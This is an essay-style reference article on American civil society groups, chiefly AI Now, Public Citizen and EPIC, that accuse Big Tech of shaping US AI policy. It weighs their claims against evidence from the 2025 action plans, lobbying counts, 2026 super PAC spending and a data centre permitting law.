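# Civil society critics of corporate power over US AI policy

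## Who are the critics, and what do they object to?

Some American research institutes, consumer organisations and civil liberties groups argue that the US government makes artificial intelligence (AI) policy largely to benefit a few companies. They mean mainly Big Tech, chiefly Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, and increasingly newer AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics say these companies lobby against binding rules and officials oblige them, leaving little protection for the people AI systems hurt, such as job applicants, patients and neighbours of data centres. The AI Now Institute, Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are among the most persistent critics. The Trump administration, the industry and free-market think tanks respond that light regulation is good policy on its merits.

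### The organisations and their money

AI Now is the youngest of the three and the only one that works only on AI. Kate Crawford, a scholar at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded it at New York University in 2017, and it has been independent since mid-2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West co-direct it. It is best known for policy research, including long reports in 2023 and 2025, but its staff also testify and organise. Myers West appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. According to AI Now Institute's *Press* page, the institute and the media group More Perfect Union held a "People's AI Assembly" in New York on 19 October, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused the federal government of abdicating on AI.

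Foundations pay for this work, and AI Now takes nothing from corporate donors. The MacArthur Foundation, in *10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, announced $2 million for AI Now's work on national security. The Ford Foundation, in *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, reported another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund whose founding partners include the Omidyar Network and the Packard Foundation. AI Now's policy therefore doesn't exclude money from technology fortunes, since Pierre Omidyar founded eBay and David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard. AI Now has also taken company money in the past. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a critical profile on a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Microsoft Research and Google's DeepMind among its past funders.

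The profile also cites an accusation by the Daily Wire, a right-wing outlet, that groups with Omidyar money placed their people in Biden-era regulatory agencies. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, did appoint Kak, Myers West and Whittaker to advise it on AI. AI Now describes the invitation as an honour. Critics complain when industry has this sort of access. Still, seats in an informal strategy group that later disbanded are weak evidence that a donor steered the FTC.

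Public Citizen is older and works on far more issues. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and it lobbies Congress, sues, and petitions agencies on matters from drug safety to trade. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, said it had more than a million members and supporters in his *Written Testimony* (2026) to a Senate subcommittee. According to its *Annual Report* page, it takes no corporate or government money and is funded mostly by individual donations and foundation grants. Its charitable arm, the Public Citizen Foundation, had revenue of $26.7 million in the year to September 2025, including $15.2 million in contributions and $8.1 million in grants, according to the foundation's *Financial Statements*. The foundation spent $2.3 million on litigation and $4.1 million on energy, its largest programme, but the statements don't list AI spending separately.

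EPIC dates from 1994 and works on privacy law. Its lawyers file complaints with agencies, comment on proposed rules, advise legislators and submit friend-of-the-court briefs. Alan Butler is its executive director. EPIC also refuses corporate and government sponsorship, but it welcomes *cy pres* awards. When money is left in a class-action settlement fund after the class members have received their shares, a court may approve giving it to a charity that serves similar interests. EPIC's *Cy Pres Awards* lists suits over Google Street View, Google Plus and Facebook among the cases in which courts have approved EPIC as a recipient. Some of its income can therefore come from companies it criticises, but this is a poor way for a company to buy goodwill, because it pays as a defendant and a judge must approve the recipient. If the arrangement biases EPIC, it is presumably in favour of more privacy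 lawsuits.

The critics also include groups beyond these three. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, studies how communities live with AI and other data-driven technology. The Open Markets Institute works on monopoly and competition law, and of all these groups it proposes the most far-reaching changes to the industry's structure.

### Where AI policy comes from

Congress often writes federal laws in broad terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details. Before issuing a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note that scholars connect gridlock in Congress with presidents' growing reliance on rulemaking and on executive orders, which instruct agencies directly. Presidents can issue and revoke these orders quickly. President Trump rescinded President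 Biden's main order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025.

By the summer of 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislatures had begun to pass their own instead. Much of the dispute is therefore about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In early July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

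### Regulatory capture, and three claims that people run together

The critics' central idea is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the industry they are meant to govern, at the expense of the public. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines the term more broadly, as any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Under that definition, almost every law that attracts lobbying is captured, so the term is less useful as a criticism. The narrower definition, which is close to the one in *Brainrot* (2026), requires that regulation has turned away from the public interest.

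Critics' statements often slide between three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **The industry is concentrated.** A few firms control the computing capacity, data, money and distribution that AI depends on. This is a claim about markets, and market shares and ownership can settle much of it.
- **The industry shapes policy.** Officials would have decided differently had the companies not lobbied, donated, advised or supplied staff. Here the evidence has to bear on what would have happened otherwise, which is much harder to establish.
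- **The resulting policy harms the public.** People are worse off than they would be under some realistic alternative, after counting what the alternative would cost.

Concentration, influence and harm can each occur without the others. Very large companies can lose in Congress, as supporters of the moratorium did. An industry can get a rule changed by pointing out a technical mistake in it, and everyone may be better off. An administration that dislikes regulation on principle may adopt a harmful policy that lobbyists also want, even if their lobbying made no difference. Capture in the narrow sense requires both influence and harm. Concentration makes it easier, but a fragmented industry with a good trade association can also capture a regulator.

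A match between a company's wish list and a government's decision proves little about the company's influence, a point Tran and colleagues attribute to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Their own study examines one channel of influence, public comments. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal requests for input related to AI and extracted the sources each commenter cited. After adjusting for length, they found that business commenters cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against the theory that companies capture regulators by burying them in technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means of capture. Their data cover only public submissions, so they cannot rule out influence through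 private meetings, appointments or campaign money.

Opponents of regulation also worry about capture. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome, so a rush to regulate may let those companies write the rules. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued similarly in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central AI regulator would be open to capture, even without corruption. He also expected pressure from established professions and industries with something to lose, including lawyers, teachers and healthcare. Both sides think government is vulnerable because it depends on the companies for knowledge. AI Now and its allies want rules strong enough to withstand this, while the sceptics would rather limit the government powers that could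 be captured.

### Two action plans in July 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan, and the White House took comments from industry, academia and civil society. On 22 July, the day before the White House published its plan, more than 90 organisations launched a rival People's AI Action Plan, an effort AI Now helped lead. The signatories included many groups from outside technology policy, such as the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East, Color Of Change, Friends of the Earth and Memphis Community Against Pollution. By March 2026 the Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* entry put the number of organisations at more than 130.

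Despite its name, the People's plan was a joint statement, not a detailed programme. Its signatories asked for an AI policy that would deliver public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. They said Americans need good jobs, clean and affordable energy, safe online spaces for children and relief from technology monopolies, among other things. They also wanted teachers, workers, patients and others affected by AI to decide where institutions use it, and to be able to rule out some uses altogether. They left the specifics to the member organisations, whose reports and campaigns were collected on the coalition's website (Common Dreams, 2025). *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* makes some of the most concrete proposals. It calls for blocking mergers and exclusive partnerships that entrench dominant firms, separating parts of those firms' businesses,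 requiring them to sell computing power on fair terms, and making it easier for customers to switch cloud provider.

The White House plan was longer and far more specific, with three "pillars" and over 90 recommended federal actions. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, however, described its goals as nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). The document archive AGORA reproduces most of the plan's text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

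The first pillar, on innovation, contains most of what angered the critics. The administration told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It asked them to weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when handing out discretionary AI funding, though it said it respected states' right to pass "prudent laws". The FTC was to review investigations begun under Biden and seek changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Federal standards-setters were to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from their guide to managing AI risk. The second pillar, on construction, includes lighter environmental review for data centres, federal land to build them on, and more electricity. The third, on foreign policy, combines exporting American chips, models and software to allies with tighter controls to keep advanced chips from adversaries.

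Before anyone outside government could read the final plan, Kak and Myers West said in the AI Now Institute's launch statement that it was "written by Big Tech interests". They based the charge on who was writing the plan and what the industry had asked for. They had some evidence on the first point. David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the president's AI and crypto adviser, developed the plan with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the president launched it at an event put on with help from a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. After publication, several companies and trade bodies pointed out their contributions. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of supportive statements, Anthropic says many of the recommendations reflect its own submission, and the Business Software Alliance says the plan advances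 its proposals on AI talent.

But so does the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors, which is not part of Big Tech. According to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*, the plan's main staff drafter was Dean Ball, who had published his case against a central regulator three months earlier. So at least the deregulatory parts of the plan could well reflect conviction rather than lobbying. Other parts are not what industry would be expected to ask for. Export controls reduce chip makers' sales. The government also proposed to buy language models only from developers whose systems it considers free of "top-down ideological bias", a condition that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised on free-speech grounds. And it wanted to replace voluntary promises with enforceable screening of synthetic DNA orders at every institution with federal research funding.

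The supporters' case rested on growth, China and the record of light regulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" for prosperity and national security, and Joel Kaplan of Meta wrote of fierce competition with China. NetChoice, a trade association, cited Europe, which it said regulates first and has no serious technology sector. In *TPA Celebrates the Introduction of the White House AI Plan* (2025), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance compared AI to the internet, which it said flourished because government mostly stayed out of the way. Consistent with that view, the alliance also objected to the plan's federal investments as likely to waste money and crowd out private innovation. These arguments address the critics' claim of harm but not their other two claims, since a policy that companies wrote for themselves might still make the country richer.

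Critics' reactions to the finished document varied. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collects their statements. Butler of EPIC called it "yet another gift to Big Tech". Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, another coalition member, argued that limited access to data, computing power and research talent holds back new AI companies, so cutting regulation without fixing that mostly helps the firms that already have these resources. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had also signed the People's plan, disliked the document as a whole but welcomed its support for open models, testing and security.

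Kak told reporters at the launch that whenever the coalition raised jobs, air, water or children, the answer would be "But what about China?" She urged Americans to reject the premise that the industry was overregulated. She had a point about Congress, since there was no general federal AI statute to repeal. The supporters' complaint about state legislatures and the FTC had more substance, and the plan targeted both.

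## How does AI Now argue that AI policy serves a concentrated industry?

Kak's complaint about "But what about China?" was already more than two years old. *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) had named rivalry with China as one of three advantages that keep AI under the control of a few large companies. AI Now's next big report, *Artificial Power* (June 2025), kept that argument and added an account of the industry's finances and of the ideas that win it public support.

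### From market power to public policy

AI Now's argument starts from data and computing power, which AI depends on and few companies own. Companies that already track people's behaviour on a large scale have an edge in building consumer products, and they buy other firms to extend it. Training and running large models takes chips, data centres and scarce engineers. Only a handful of companies run large enough infrastructure, and startups rent it from them. Kak and Myers West call these startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" and say that they generally compete to be bought. To show what an owner can do to its customers, they note that in March 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, threatened to restrict access to Bing search data for customers developing potential rivals to OpenAI's GPT-4.

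The third advantage is political. Officials who regard AI companies as assets in a contest with China have reason to help them rather than restrain them. The whole argument depends on this step, because owning data and computers explains why the market is concentrated but not why the government favors the companies. It is also the hardest step to prove, because officials can worry about China without any company's prompting, in which case the companies benefit by luck rather than through their own power.

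Kak and Myers West doubt that audits, which test an algorithm for errors or bias, would work against companies with this much money and expertise. Audits leave outsiders to find the harm, and a growing industry sells them even though there are no agreed standards. Companies can also support audits to avoid stricter rules. In Washington state, Microsoft backed a facial recognition law that required audits and consultation, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use outright.

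That example shows what Microsoft preferred, but it doesn't show that legislators would otherwise have passed a ban. AI Now also relies a good deal on outside testing. To show that algorithms worsen inequality in healthcare, Kak and Myers West cite a 2019 study in *Science* that found racial bias in a system for managing patients' care. They accept that such work has been crucial and that audits could be useful alongside firm prohibitions, but they object to audits as the main policy.

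Kak and Myers West would rather make companies show that they comply with the law and aren't causing harm, ideally before release. Governments already ask something similar of food and medicine producers and, after repeated crises, of banks. The comparison with medicine is weaker than it seems, because a drug company has to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, and a general-purpose language model has no single stated use. Approval would also cost a startup proportionally more than it costs Google, so the rule could entrench the companies AI Now wants to weaken. Kak and Myers West would combine it with stricter merger control and new antitrust laws, which address the risk of entrenchment better than the problem with the medicine comparison.

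AI Now wants bright-line rules that forbid some uses outright, whatever a company can show. It would ban emotion recognition, which it considers pseudoscience, particularly at work, where it thinks employers have no business inferring workers' inner states. It also proposes red lines around automated hiring and firing, and strict limits on the data that companies collect about consumers. Such rules suit AI Now's theory because, if regulators depend on companies for knowledge, it helps to have rules that outsiders can check and that leave little to negotiate. But a bright-line rule forbids good uses along with bad ones, so a ban on automated hiring would also stop a system that treated applicants more fairly than the manager it replaced.

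### What *Artificial Power* adds

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, try to explain why governments keep helping an industry that they think has delivered so little. They blame four ideas, the first of which is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They argue that once people believe AGI is near and will cure cancer or fix the climate, they will accept almost any harm along the way. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. Brennan and colleagues see a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which missed its own goals although the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly from fear of Japan.

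Another idea is that the industry is too big to fail. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend about $300 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure in 2025. Seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500 share index, so a crash in AI would hurt the whole stock market. Governments of any party therefore have a reason to keep money going into the industry.

Brennan and colleagues think companies used to invoke the arms race with China mainly to resist laws, including a federal privacy law and the antitrust bills of 2022. Under Biden, and more so under Trump, it came in their view to justify active support, such as subsidies and federal land for data centres. Brennan and colleagues concede that the same policy includes export controls on chips, which left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy".

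The last argument Brennan and colleagues dispute is that regulation stifles innovation. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was essential, but 15 months later he was lobbying against what they call a minor safety provision. Their main example is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to oppose it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Brennan and colleagues argue that good rules can help innovation by giving newcomers a fair chance. They point out that the chip designer Arm did well on the stock market after its proposed merger with Nvidia fell through, which supports their argument but is only one case.

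### Who pays if AI disappoints?

*Artificial Power* argues that the big cloud companies will profit whether AI stays expensive to run or becomes cheap. Every question to a chatbot uses computing power, so if that stays scarce, Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit from owning it. If models become cheap, the profit moves to whoever owns the office software, phones and advertising systems through which people use them, and these are mostly the same companies. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that matched leading American ones at much lower cost, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Under the terms that Brennan and colleagues describe, Microsoft also received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, while OpenAI spent more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services.

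If demand for AI collapses, companies could use some data centres for ordinary storage and let the leases on others lapse. Electricity utilities would be worse off, because they build power lines and plants that last for decades, while their minimum contracts with large customers run for about two years on average. Other customers could end up paying for equipment nobody needs. Brennan and colleagues say that data centres had already raised bills in Georgia by 37% in under two years. States also give up tax revenue. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity for up to 50 years, which could cost it $1.7 billion for a single large site.

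The chapter's title, "Heads I win, tails you lose", overstates the case. Brennan and colleagues themselves say that specialised AI facilities are hard to reuse and that a crash could leave Big Tech with billions of dollars in stranded assets. There is good support for the weaker claim that the companies might still push part of their losses onto utilities and taxpayers.

### The bubble claim, eighteen months later

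Brennan and colleagues wrote that no profit-making uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon", and that AI was a bubble. Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion in a year, and investors valued it at $61.5 billion. OpenAI had lost $5 billion and was valued at $300 billion.

The statement about the horizon has not held up well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Customers have evidently found uses worth paying for. But OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Doubts about its business model therefore remain reasonable.

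It is still unclear whether AI is a bubble. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 28 times the valuation that Brennan and colleagues thought too high. Investors who heeded the warning missed a large gain, but the rise in price doesn't disprove the claim that prices are too high.

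Brennan and colleagues misjudged the technology more seriously. They dismissed Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, as a narrow measure. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and Anthropic reported a score of 74.2%, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Brennan and colleagues also sided with scholars who hold that AI cannot create and only remixes what people have made. In October 2026, however, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Original mathematics of this kind is harder to dismiss as narrow than an exam is.

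The AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation*, part of its guide to data centre policy, still describes AI technologies as "largely unproven". That is out of date as a description of what models can do, but easier to defend as a claim about economic benefits. The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

AI Now's case depends less on AI failing than the tone of *Artificial Power* suggests. Brennan and colleagues say in their opening paragraph that their conclusion holds "whether or not the technology even works well". If AI works, the owners of computing power and distribution have more to sell, which strengthens the argument about concentration, although Anthropic's valuation suggests that a company dependent on those owners can grow as large as they are. Better models also don't give a rejected applicant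 any way to contest a decision she never knew an algorithm had made. Technical flaws won't disappear everywhere at once either, because software can check a proof line by line but nothing comparable checks a decision to stop someone's benefits.

The claim that the public gets almost nothing in return fails. If AI speeds up medical research or makes services cheaper, a policy that enriches a few companies might still leave most people better off than the alternatives, and critics would have to show the harm use by use. AI Now is reluctant to argue this way. Brennan and colleagues call asking whether a particular AI system is good or bad "blinkered" and want to discuss the power of the whole industry. That is a fair subject, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to buy a diagnostic tool.

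### AI Now on extinction risk

Brennan and colleagues also reject the warning that AGI could kill or disempower humanity. They regard this danger as speculation about systems that are in reality flawed, and they think the people who warn of it have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In their view, the warnings advertise AI by implying that it is powerful enough to end the world, and they feed the arms race because nobody wants China to have such a machine first. The warnings also drew governments into voluntary arrangements with the companies. The British and American AI safety institutes worked out many of their standards with firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI. Meanwhile, Brennan and colleagues argue, politicians paid less attention to people already being harmed by faulty systems.

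A belief can be both useful to a company and true, so showing who gains from talk of extinction is not evidence about how likely extinction is. Brennan and colleagues do offer some evidence on AGI itself, a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. But the survey came before the results of 2026, and it covered only one route to AGI, not whether AGI would be safe.

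SB 1047 is also a problem for AI Now's argument that fears of catastrophe are good for business, because those fears were a main motive for the bill and much of the industry fought it hard. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had slowed down, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended. AI Now could fairly answer that six weeks is not long and that companies shouldn't be setting their own pace.

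AI Now and people who fear that AI could cause human extinction are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Both want developers to prove their systems safe before release. Some of AI Now's allies have noticed this overlap. Weissman of Public Citizen gave feedback on *Artificial Power*, and in November 2026 his organisation joined a lawsuit that relies on company leaders' own warnings of catastrophe.

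### The roadmap, and a "backdoor bailout"

*Artificial Power* ends with a Roadmap for Action that makes two demands about building support before it turns to policy. The first is for campaigners to present the AI industry as an opponent of working people, using issues such as data centres and prices or wages set by algorithm. The second is for unions to bargain over how employers use AI and eventually over the direction of the whole sector. The policy demand is a "zero trust" agenda of bright-line rules against the most harmful uses, regulation at every stage of an AI system's life, and an end to companies evaluating themselves. The roadmap also calls for campaigners to connect separate fights, for instance by using privacy law against market power, and to promote innovation that does not centre on AI.

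The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act overhauls federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), which the AI Now Institute published six days before the Senate vote, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It said the bill overrides the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over Big Tech, and gives ratepayers only token protection in return for a huge expansion of data centres. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on 19 November 2026, the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it on 3 December.

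"Bailout" is a stretch, because the word normally means rescuing a failing company with public money, and the law's main provisions give AI companies none. Blum (2026) reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that the law speeds up permits, narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits. AI Now uses the word broadly. In slides for an April 2026 webinar, the AI Now Institute (2026) said a government bailout was "already underway", and *Artificial Power* had compared public investment and government purchases of AI to a bailout. Still, Blum calls power the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure, so the industry benefits greatly from a law that removes part of that obstacle.

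The complaint about local power has more substance. Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the law expands federal authority to approve large transmission lines, and that critics say it curtails tribes' role in historic preservation reviews. The law also limits who can sue and weakens courts' ability to block construction, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026). But federal authority over transmission lines does not include the power to make a county accept a data centre.

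The sponsors reply that data centres will cover their own costs. Senator Martin Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, said they could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reported that this is roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. Data centres would therefore have paid some $20 billion anyway. The extra $35 billion comes to $3.5 billion a year, little more than 1% of what the four largest builders planned to spend in 2025, so the companies will hardly notice it. The change might matter more to ratepayers, who would presumably have covered most of that amount.

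The law also directly addresses a problem that AI Now had raised, the danger of short contracts and stranded equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), utilities must obtain financial guarantees or other funding from an operator before they build for it, and an operator that ends its contract may still owe the grid costs. But data centres can also raise everyone's bills just by competing for the available electricity, and a rule about who pays for power lines doesn't prevent that. A House committee had advanced a broader bill in July that also covered upgrades to generation and local distribution, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*, but it would have left state regulators to consider how to make data centres pay.

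AI Now told Congress that it had to choose between Silicon Valley and local communities, but support for the law extended beyond the technology industry. Many unions, fossil fuel companies and renewable energy companies also welcomed it, because they wanted protection from an administration that had been obstructing their projects. Fifteen Senate Democrats voted for it, while most House Democrats and most large environmental groups opposed it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission now has 90 days to propose rules on how data centres will share grid costs, and Geman expects more lobbying over what they pay.

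## Does the evidence show that industry money shapes federal policy?

Lobbying over data centres was growing fast well before Congress passed the permitting law. The number of federal lobbyists who mentioned data centres in their filings rose from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025. These figures come from Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), an attempt to count everyone who lobbies the federal government on AI.

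### Counting lobbyists

American lobbyists have to report whom they work for and which issues they raise. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the reports in the House of Representatives' database from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and counted each lobbyist with at least one match in a given year. The total barely changed until 2022, when it was 1,332. By 2025 it had reached 3,570, or 26% of all federal lobbyists.

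They also counted pairs of lobbyists and clients, so a lobbyist who worked on AI for two clients counted as two pairs. The number of pairs rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years. It grew faster than the number of lobbyists because the average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the pairs in 2025, and the rest involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients.

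Both counts are rough. A tax lobbyist who mentions AI once counts as an AI lobbyist for the whole year, and Tanglis and O'Grady say that these lobbyists also work on many other issues. But the search misses filings that mention only "energy infrastructure", and work that lobbyists don't have to disclose. For example, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission runs a consulting firm that represents data centre companies in the rule-making of a large regional power market. The web version gives the growth in data centre lobbyists as 449% in one place and nearly 500% in another. The first figure is wrong, since a rise from 68 to 406 is 497%.

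The numbers don't fit well with the idea that a few companies dominate. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google account for 211 of the 6,110 pairs, about 3.5%. The whole software industry accounts for under a quarter, and most corporate clients are in other industries, including health care, finance and defence. Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 AI lobbyists, as many as Nvidia. These clients also don't all want the same thing. News Corp and Netflix own material that AI developers would like to train on, and a hospital association may care more about who pays for AI than about who regulates it. However, Big Tech also lobbies through trade associations, and counting lobbyists doesn't measure which clients officials respond to.

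Tanglis and O'Grady claim that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their data cannot show whether it did. Congress passed no general AI law between 2020 and 2022, when lobbying was flat, or in the next three years, when it rose sharply. The prospect of regulation may also have caused the increase in lobbying. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators started to talk about rules, which gave companies a new reason to hire lobbyists. Better evidence would be a bill that had enough votes to pass and lost them after companies intervened.

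### Money in elections

Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* put Big Tech's spending on influence during and since the 2024 elections at more than $1.1 billion. Of that, $314 million went to lobbying, $48.6 million went to President Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom, and $764.5 million was political spending by technology executives and investors. Nearly three-quarters of the political spending favoured Republicans, and Elon Musk gave nearly half of it, according to Public Citizen's *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks* (2025). If all of Musk's money went to Republicans, then only about half of the other donors' money did. Musk also had business interests in rockets, cars and a social network, so his donations are a poor measure of what the AI industry paid to influence AI policy.

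For the 2026 midterms, the industry built super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes two opposing networks of them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

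More than a quarter of this spending went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on advanced AI models, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had therefore removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

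Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their money into victories in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Sataua puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

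Weissman of Public Citizen said after the election that AI and Big Tech companies had invested "overwhelmingly on the Republican side", in a discussion published in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026). That may well be right if Musk counts, since Weissman thought he might have spent up to half a billion dollars. It is doubtful for the AI super PACs, given what they spent on Bores alone. Their two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, which wants more regulation, also have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. In one close Florida race, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican.

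The general election results are weak evidence that the AI networks' money doesn't work, because the networks spent little of it on those races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million in the bank. The $250 million defeat was mostly a defeat for cryptocurrency companies, which spent $170 million of that sum. Brian Chen of Data & Society saw the result primarily as a vote against Trump. If he is right, many of the losing Republicans would have lost anyway.

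Super PACs can also gain influence without changing who wins, and election results don't measure this influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the crypto network on which the AI super PACs modelled themselves. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donation to a sure winner can't affect the election, but it can earn goodwill from someone who will soon vote on bills. The threat of spending against a legislator might also work, although it became less frightening after November.

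The industry is likely to court the winners next. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, warns Democrats that companies will try to draw them back towards self-regulation. Haven, who runs Data & Society, recalls that Congress held hearings after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 but passed no privacy law. In 2023 the Senate held forums on AI, which led to a document asking committees to consider various concerns. Republicans controlled at least one chamber in both cases, so 2021 and 2022 offer better evidence of Democrats giving way. Democrats then held both chambers and the presidency but passed neither a general privacy law nor the main antitrust bills aimed at Big Tech.

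### Looking for capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness in computing in June 2026, took a wider view of influence. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of regulatory capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate
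- market influence, such as setting technical standards through a monopoly
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring or misreading existing rules
- influence on knowledge and public debate, which includes hype and funding research

Two researchers read each of 100 news articles, marked which mechanisms it reported, and then settled their differences. They arrived at 249 instances.

The number depends heavily on which articles they read. They drew 25 at random from a collection of 100 articles about capture that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from a search for Reuters coverage of AI policy around three international AI summits. The first set contained 79 instances and the second 170. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the first set but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and eleven Reuters articles contained no mechanism. The total is not limited to US policy,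 because the articles also cover the European Union and Britain. Six of ten cases of people moving between government and industry were American.

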